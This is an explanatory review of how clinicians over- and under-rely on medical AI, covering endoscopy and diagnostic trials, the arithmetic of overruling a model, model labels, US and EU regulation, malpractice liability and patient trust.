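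The endoscopists corrected only 36% of the mistakes that the AI's advice could have corrected (relative AI reliance), and they resisted wrong advice 71% of the time (relative self-reliance). The four experts took right advice less often than the other 18 endoscopists (28% against 38%) and were no better at resisting wrong advice (72% against 71%), though four people are too few to draw much of a conclusion about experts in general.

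The counts can't show why endoscopists rejected the software's advice. Roser and colleagues attribute most of the rejections to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust advice because it comes from software, but an endoscopist may also look carefully at the marked spot and disagree. In interviews, many could give no reason except that the advice "did not feel right". The 11 who abandoned a right answer that the software shared probably just changed their minds when they saw the video again.

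Doctors don't always resist this much. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, endoscopists judging lesions followed the AI's advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and they got seven lesions right with AI for every five without it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience* reports 499 disagreements between clinicians and AI over images of the ear. The clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of these cases, and 96% of those final diagnoses were right, compared with 32% when they rejected it.

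| | Disagreements with the AI | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 of 48 |

The professors rejected the AI's answers most often, but when they did, they were right no more often than senior residents. A wrong answer after a rejection doesn't always mean the clinician rejected a correct one, since the AI may have been wrong too.

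### Physicians who scored below the model they were using

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 US physicians worked through up to six written cases each. A randomly chosen half had access to GPT-4, and their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half. The researchers then ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases three times, and its median score was 92%.

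This trial did more than any other to spread the idea that doctors fail to use good advice, but it is now dated, and the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians has other possible causes. The researchers refined their prompt before testing the model alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 had never used the chatbot or had used it less than once a month. Some of them probably got worse answers than the researchers did. The estimate is also rough. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30.

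*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two later trials that made the same three-way comparison, and the gap differs considerably between them.

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (Goh, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about treatment and next steps (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Right diagnosis somewhere in a list of ten (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

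In the second trial, physicians with AI nearly matched the model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used an AI instructed to act as a collaborator, physicians with AI scored two to five points below the model.

Pooled results depend on what researchers compare the physicians with. A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026 compared clinicians with and without an LLM. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the LLM improved several measures of diagnosis on average, but the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The risk of publication bias was substantial. If disappointing trials tend to stay unpublished, the real benefit is smaller than the average suggests.

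A clinician can improve with AI and still do worse than the AI would alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. According to *RareLens* (2026), this loss tended to appear when the AI alone was better than the people alone. In that paper's own study, physicians also improved when they used a model for rare diseases, but still scored lower than the model. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that clinicians and AI working together rarely got the full benefit of both, and that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

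### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician reviews them all. She corrects 30 of its 50 errors but wrongly overrules 4% of its right answers, which is 38 cases. That leaves 950 + 30 − 38 = 942 correct answers, so her review lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.2%. If she had wrongly overruled only 2% of the right answers, or 19 cases, accuracy would have risen to 96.1%.

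The highest rate of wrong overruling that does no net harm is:

*break-even rate = share of errors corrected × (model's error rate ÷ model's accuracy)*

Here clinicians break even with the model if they overrule 0.6 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or about 3.2%, of its right answers. The Barrett's endoscopists avoided 36% of the software's errors, so their break-even point on the same formula was about 6%, but they overruled 19% of its right answers.

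The next table keeps the clinician the same, correcting 60% of errors and overruling 4% of right answers, and changes only the model.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy after her review | Break-even rate | Share of her overrulings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.8% | 15% | 79% |
| 95% | 94.2% | 3.2% | 44% |
| 99% | 95.6% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 96.0% | 0.06% | 1.5% |

The last column falls for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false on a ward where sepsis is rare.

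Rare errors are also harder to notice. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A clinician reviewing a 99% accurate model is in much the same position, so she would probably correct fewer than 60% of its errors.

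However, the table doesn't account for a sensible clinician overruling a model less often as it improved. To adjust in this way, she would need to know how accurate the model is on her own patients, and few hospitals could tell her.

The accuracy figures also count all errors equally. If the 30 errors she corrects are missed cancers and the 38 she introduces are unnecessary scans, patients are better off with her overrides, at 94.2% accuracy, than with the model alone at 95%. Overruling "possible cancer" and sending the patient home is much riskier than overruling "harmless" to run another test, which usually carries little risk. A hospital could reasonably let any clinician add a test on her own but ask her to get a second opinion before dismissing a warning.

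Average results don't settle whether to follow the model when the clinician knows something that isn't in the record, such as an allergy the patient has just mentioned.

### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler and the investors and executives Neal and Vinod Khosla made a general case in *JAMA* against having physicians review AI's work. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, names five tasks on which they think generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who checks its work will probably make care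 worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some clinical work without a physician by 2030.

In an interview reported by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argued that doctors who correct a model that is right 99.9% of the time can also introduce errors, and that the better the model gets, the more likely a correction is to be wrong. The last row of the table above supports this, as long as the doctor keeps overruling the model at the same rate.

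Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies that compare AI with physicians or standard care. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as few doctors do in practice. One cited trial did involve real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

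Most of the other evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. They also leave out radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Two of the four authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which provides primary care with AI, and his son Neal is Curai's chief executive.

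That is a reason to examine how they chose their evidence. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on the 92% score from Goh's trial, which came from GPT-4, also an older model. This is partly defensible, because newer models could do better than an old model's poor score and would probably at least match its good one. But that reasoning applies only to the model's score. They also use Goh's trial as their example of physicians making a model's results worse, and this effect was much smaller in later trials.

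Their inference from "on average" to "likely" is also weak. Vaccaro's review averages over the workflows researchers happened to test, many of which had a person judge every case. It doesn't show what would happen if clinicians reviewed only the cases where the model's confidence was low, or could overrule it only in favour of a more cautious decision.

### The replies

The American Medical Association (AMA) had adopted a policy in June that AI should stay under physician oversight. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the article by asking whether performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine. "I don't think it is," he said. The AMA's framework for the physician's role, published the same week, lists five lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of technology.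 *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the AMA and five specialty societies objected in October to descriptions of AI as smarter than doctors.

Much of this does not rebut the JAMA argument, because Emanuel and his co-authors wrote about cognitive tasks such as diagnosis. A doctor can be indispensable to a frightened patient and still make the diagnosis worse by overruling the software. The association also has a stake in the debate, since it represents the people whose work is in question. Wachter (2026) makes the point about human contact more carefully in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. He expects AI to master even the untidy work of turning a patient's story into a clear problem, but thinks patients will still value the other things physicians bring.

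The most useful reply comes from *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*. Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Hospitals learned that doing better on a measurable step, such as following a guideline, doesn't always leave patients better off, and most of the evidence for AI concerns such steps. In a randomised trial he cites from Kenyan primary care clinics, an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often.

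The Kenyan trial tested clinicians using AI, so it can't show how AI would have performed alone. Emanuel could even say that it fits his view. But the trial does show that better paperwork is poor evidence of better health, which applies whether or not a doctor is involved. Emanuel agrees that real-world trials are scarce. He blames this on a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment, which makes such trials hard to run.

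### Comparisons on real patients' records

Two studies from 2026, both listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, are closer to clinical practice than tests on written cases. Brodeur and colleagues compared second opinions from OpenAI's o1 with those of attending physicians, using the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when there was least information, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians did so in 55.3%, a difference of nine patients. The doctors who scored the answers didn't know which came from the model.

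Ferber and colleagues built a simulated emergency department from real patients' records. Their AI agent, which used GPT-4o and o1-preview, could look up results and order tests. On 311 cases it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians, and it requested more of the relevant procedures (53.5% against 38.3%). But there were only eight possible diagnoses, and some of the physicians were radiologists or blood and cancer specialists, who don't normally run an emergency department. The researchers also generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay. These summaries probably leave out the false leads that a real patient offers.

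These results weaken the objection that models do well only on tidy cases. Adam Rodman, who worked on the Boston study, claims only this much for it in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026). Someone had already examined those patients and decided what to write down, which Rodman doesn't think models can do. Neither study changed anyone's treatment. Both models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably score higher, but higher scores wouldn't address either limitation.

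### Deferring, scrutinising or collaborating

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu doubt that following wrong advice shows a bias towards machines. They propose deciding how much weight to give the clinician and the model on a given task by comparing their accuracy and how much their errors differ. If the model is clearly better and the clinician seldom catches its mistakes, she should defer to it. If the model is less accurate, she should scrutinise its advice before letting it change her mind. Collaboration is worth the effort when each is often right where the other is wrong.

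Which scans readers get wrong matters as much as how many they get wrong. Two readers who are each right on 80 of 100 scans gain nothing from each other if they miss the same 20. If they never miss the same scan, at least one of them is right on each scan, but it is hard to know which one when they disagree.

Two endoscopy tasks give different results. In the table below, the Barrett's column uses the counts from Roser and colleagues. The polyp column is derived from the accuracy figures quoted earlier from Baydili and colleagues, assuming that the endoscopists and the AI judged the same polyps and chose between two diagnoses.

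| Per 100 cases | Barrett's oesophagus | Bowel polyps |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 23 | 7 |
| Only the endoscopist right | 7 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 18 |

**Barrett's oesophagus.** When only one of the AI and the endoscopist is right, the AI is right 23 times out of 30, so an endoscopist with no special reason to doubt it should follow it. She could still add something, because she is right on seven of its 15 errors. To do so, she would have to overrule the AI on those seven without also overruling it on some of the 23, which the endoscopists in the study failed to do.

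The steadiness of the heat map may help endoscopists decide whether to follow the model. Some marks stayed on a spot for more than three seconds, while others flickered. Steady marks accounted for 82.2% of the changes that corrected a mistake, but only 37.5% of those that introduced one. A clinic could therefore have endoscopists accept steady marks and ask a colleague about flickering ones. This rule doesn't help when the software marks nothing, so an endoscopist who sees a suspicious spot there should still take a biopsy.

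For bowel polyps, the endoscopist is slightly more accurate than the AI, and when only one of them is right, it is more often her. She should keep her own diagnosis unless the AI points out something she can see for herself. Working together helps little because the two make largely the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about seven polyps in 100. In fact, both are wrong on 18, so even someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right only 82% of the time, though the laboratory can catch the remaining errors.

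The result for polyps applies only to that software and those endoscopists. In the experiment by van der Zander and colleagues, a different AI diagnosed about 85% of polyps correctly and the endoscopists 69%, which would put the same task much closer to the Barrett's column. A hospital therefore can't take the answer from a published study, but it can fill in the four rows for its own staff if they record a diagnosis before seeing the software's and the laboratory then examines every polyp for a few months.

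## What users must be told about a model

An endoscopist can judge when to defer to her software only if someone has told her how accurate it is and where it fails. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed putting this information on a one-page "Model Facts" label, similar to the labels on foods and drugs. The US government later required some developers to disclose much of the same information, but repealed the requirement in October 2026.

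### What goes on a label

The label grew out of a question about a model that predicts, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The hospital team that built the model planned to use it to start conversations about palliative care early, and someone at a planning meeting asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. That would have been dangerous, because a low score could depend on the treatment that past patients received, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. The model's fact sheet, published in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital*, therefore warns clinicians not to use the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit treatment.

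Sendak and colleagues' example label, for a sepsis model, has sections for the model's name, location and version, how it calculates the score, how well it performed, directions for use, and warnings. The table shows how a hospital might fill in a similar label for the general-ward alert with 80% sensitivity. The details are invented, and the rows on patient groups and the last check are additions to the original headings.

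| Part of the label | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Name, place and version | Sepsis alert, version 2, general wards of this hospital |
| Intended use | Prompts a nurse to examine the patient; does not diagnose sepsis or choose treatment |
| Training population | Adults admitted to three other hospitals between 2018 and 2021 |
| Performance here | Finds 16 of every 20 cases; 16 of every 114 alerts are right |
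| Performance by group | Finds 82% of cases in patients aged 35 and over, and 41% in younger patients |
| Known failures | Gives no reliable score before the first blood count |
| Warnings | Do not use in intensive care, or after a patient's first episode of sepsis |
| Last check | March 2026, on this hospital's own patients |

A nurse could act on most of these entries, but not on an AUC, which Sendak and colleagues say gives "no actionable guidance" to a clinician who receives an alert.

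A model's accuracy changes with the hospital and the software version, so its label has to change too. Sendak and colleagues want each new site to write its own label and a committee to approve both the model and the label, much as hospital committees already oversee medicines.

### Whether labels help clinicians decide

Sendak and colleagues did not test whether the label improves decisions, and they said its layout needed rigorous evaluation. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* thought colleagues might ignore or misunderstand information about a model unless it was easy to find and clearly written. They wanted it available in the software at all times and complained about developers' jargon. Their opinions can't show that a better label leads to better decisions.

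Drug labels have a stronger record. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues tested a "drug facts box", a table of a drug's benefits and harms, on members of the public. Of the people given the box, 68% picked the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements. But they were comparing two products without time pressure, whereas a nurse responding to an alert has to apply general figures to one patient within minutes.

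The study of Danish GPs by Huang and colleagues offers a closer but less encouraging comparison. The GPs knew the AI tool's sensitivity and specificity but still misjudged its results. A label should therefore give the share of alerts that are right, as the table does, as well as the figures needed to calculate it.

A hospital could test a label that states a tool's limits by giving it to half of its nurses and showing all of them the same past cases, some outside those limits. It would need to count both how often nurses followed the tool's wrong advice and how often they rejected its correct advice.

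### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. These include who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. The US health department said the rule would help clinical users assess an algorithm's fairness, validity and safety (HHS, 2023). Certified software supports care in more than 96% of US hospitals.

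The requirement ends when the rule known as HTI-5 takes effect. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. ONC, the HHS office that certifies record software, published the rule on 28 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule removes both the 31 attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

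In the proposed rule, the office, then called ASTP/ONC, said developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information during care. It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened a source attribute, or that patients had benefited (ASTP/ONC, 2025). In 2023 it had estimated that disclosure could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, assuming it would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models, but it now thinks that assumption was wrong.

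That is a lack of evidence after less than a year, and the reports about clinicians came from the companies that had to do the work. Still, it is plausible that few nurses read 31 facts about an alert.

Most of the public comments opposed repealing the disclosures. Some commenters argued that their main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. In a letter to the office, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to nutrition labels. The final rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still repeals the disclosures.

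The commenters seem to have the better argument. Purchasing committees rarely publish what they read, so we can infer little about them from the lack of public evidence, and only the developer can answer most of the questions a hospital should ask before relying on a tool. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts and, as Nonalgorithmic suggests, demand it again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital.

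Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff reverse a tool's output, and cites a Medicare pilot in Texas as an example. In the pilot, AI approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the share rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers reversed the AI's decision on more than half of the requests it did not approve. The public learned this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

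### What the FDA expects of decision support software

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. But the FDA does not review all clinical software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
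3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyzes mammograms fails the first criterion and is therefore a medical device. A program that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion may be exempt. A symptom checker for patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, because its users aren't health professionals.

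The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Law firms disagree about how the new version treats automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, which had made some software more likely to count as a device. The National Law Review's fuller account says that most of that material has gone from the third criterion, but that under the fourth the FDA will now consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that the FDA still warns that clinicians can rely too much on software, especially when time is short.

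This leaves the status of a sepsis alert uncertain. AGG says software for time-critical decisions remains a medical device. The National Law Review cites at least one passage to that effect but suggests the FDA may have left it in by mistake.

The fourth criterion is in effect a disclosure rule, since a developer who wants the exemption has to show clinicians the reasons for the advice. The rule is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see those reasons will be able to judge them, which the experiments on explanations support only weakly. The FDA's attention to time pressure is sensible, because a doctor with 30 seconds can review very little.

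### Literacy, instructions and oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply AI and the organisations that use it. Three of its articles concern what users know.

Article 4 requires suppliers and organisations such as hospitals to take steps to give their staff enough AI literacy for the systems they use. How much is enough depends on the staff's training, the setting and the patients affected. The article doesn't prescribe a course, which is reasonable because there is little evidence that any particular course works.

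Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which generally include AI medical devices. Suppliers must provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also explain how to interpret the output and maintain the system. They cover most of what is on a Model Facts label, but they go to the hospital, which still has to pass the useful parts on to nurses.

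Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Under the article, those people should also stay aware of automation bias. It has no matching provision about rejecting good advice, which was the bigger problem among the Barrett's endoscopists.

Clinicians who have the right to overrule a model may not use it well. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) argue that a clinician can keep formal responsibility while in practice deferring to the model. They want clinicians to check an output against the patient in front of them and to record why they followed or rejected it in high-stakes cases, such as decisions to detain a patient.

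The literacy duty took effect on 2 February 2025. Madeira and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the main starting date for the duties on high-risk systems, with a later date for some AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For medical devices, the Act originally set the date at August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to as late as August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws. It also proposed replacing the literacy duty on companies and hospitals with a duty on governments to encourage literacy. Hospitals should check the Act's current consolidated text on both points. Under either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not bind the makers of most AI medical devices in December 2026, although European device law already requires instructions for use.

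### How liability pushes clinicians

A radiologist who thinks the software has flagged a harmless shadow may worry about how dismissing the flag would look in court if she were wrong. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the worry is justified.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed when the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it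 with no AI at all.

The radiologist's error was the same in every version, so the difference came from the AI's answer. Jurors see the one patient for whom the flag was right, but not the patients whose false flags the radiologist correctly dismissed. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Good records of a tool's false alarms may therefore protect clinicians as well as patients.

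In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in her duty when she reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when she reviewed it twice. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read a scan before and after seeing the AI's output, whether or not doing so makes them more accurate. The second reading takes more time, and AJMC (2026) notes that it may not reduce liability when the AI has missed the abnormality.

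Those experiments concern advice a doctor did not take, but a 2021 experiment led by Kevin Tobia also covered treatment advice she followed. In it, 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI recommended a drug dose. They judged her more favourably if she had accepted advice to give standard care than if she had rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their view of her.

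These results suggest that juries may push doctors towards following AI, most clearly when it flags something or recommends standard care. That should reduce underreliance, but it also encourages doctors to order a scan or biopsy for every false alarm. Real juries hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and follow a judge's instructions, so the size of the effect in court is unknown.

Madeira and colleagues write that a psychiatrist in Europe might face a claim for ignoring a suicide-risk score or for trusting it. They cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists in which most reported practising defensively because of legal worries, though the survey didn't ask about AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim against the maker of defective software, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor was negligent.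 The European Commission had proposed a separate law to help people bring negligence claims involving AI, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025, so national law still decides such cases.

A short note helps whether a radiologist follows or overrides the AI. If she records what she saw before viewing the AI's output, what the AI flagged and the reason for any disagreement, a court can judge her reasoning as well as the outcome.

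### What patients think when AI agrees or disagrees with the doctor

Patients, like jurors, may judge a doctor by the AI's opinion. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed.

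Agreement made the recommendation more credible, while disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex fairly human-like, and disagreement raised perceived uncertainty most among those who thought machines were more accurate than people. Tutella's account gives no effect sizes. The problem was mild and the doctor was software, so a patient who has known her doctor for ten years might react differently.

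The experiment also tested what happens when an AI disagrees, not when a doctor only says that she uses AI. In 2025 Moritz Reis and colleagues tested this simpler disclosure by showing 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. People rated doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even if the doctor used it only for administration. The differences were small, and an advertisement gives people little other information to judge by.

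Another 2025 study, of replies to patients' messages at Duke University, found that people were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI had written the reply, but more than three quarters were satisfied whichever author the message named.

### Weighing disclosure against lost trust

A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Where no law requires disclosure, Madeira and colleagues propose that clinicians disclose AI use when it matters to a patient's consent or trust.

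Some of these reactions are reasonable. If an AI that is usually right disagrees with the doctor, the diagnosis is less certain, and the patient is right to be less sure of it. Thinking the doctor lazy is less reasonable, since consulting a second source is usually a sign of care. A doctor who hides the disagreement avoids both reactions at first, but the patient may later find the AI's report in her records and have a better reason for distrust.

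The Dr. Alex paper suggests softer wording. A doctor could say that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring, without mentioning disagreement. This might keep the patient calm, but it could also hide a choice the patient would want to make, such as whether to have a biopsy. The paper's other suggestion is better. The doctor could explain why the AI might disagree, for example because it learned mostly from patients unlike this one. The experiment didn't test either approach.

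Disclosure seems most worthwhile when the AI's output could change what the patient decides. A patient has little use for a notice that software tidied the doctor's notes. But if software has flagged a spot on the patient's scan that the doctor thinks is harmless, the doctor could tell the patient about the flag, say how many such flags turn out to be false at that hospital, explain what a second look showed, and offer a repeat scan. The doctor can give that figure only if the hospital has counted its false flags and made the count available to doctors.
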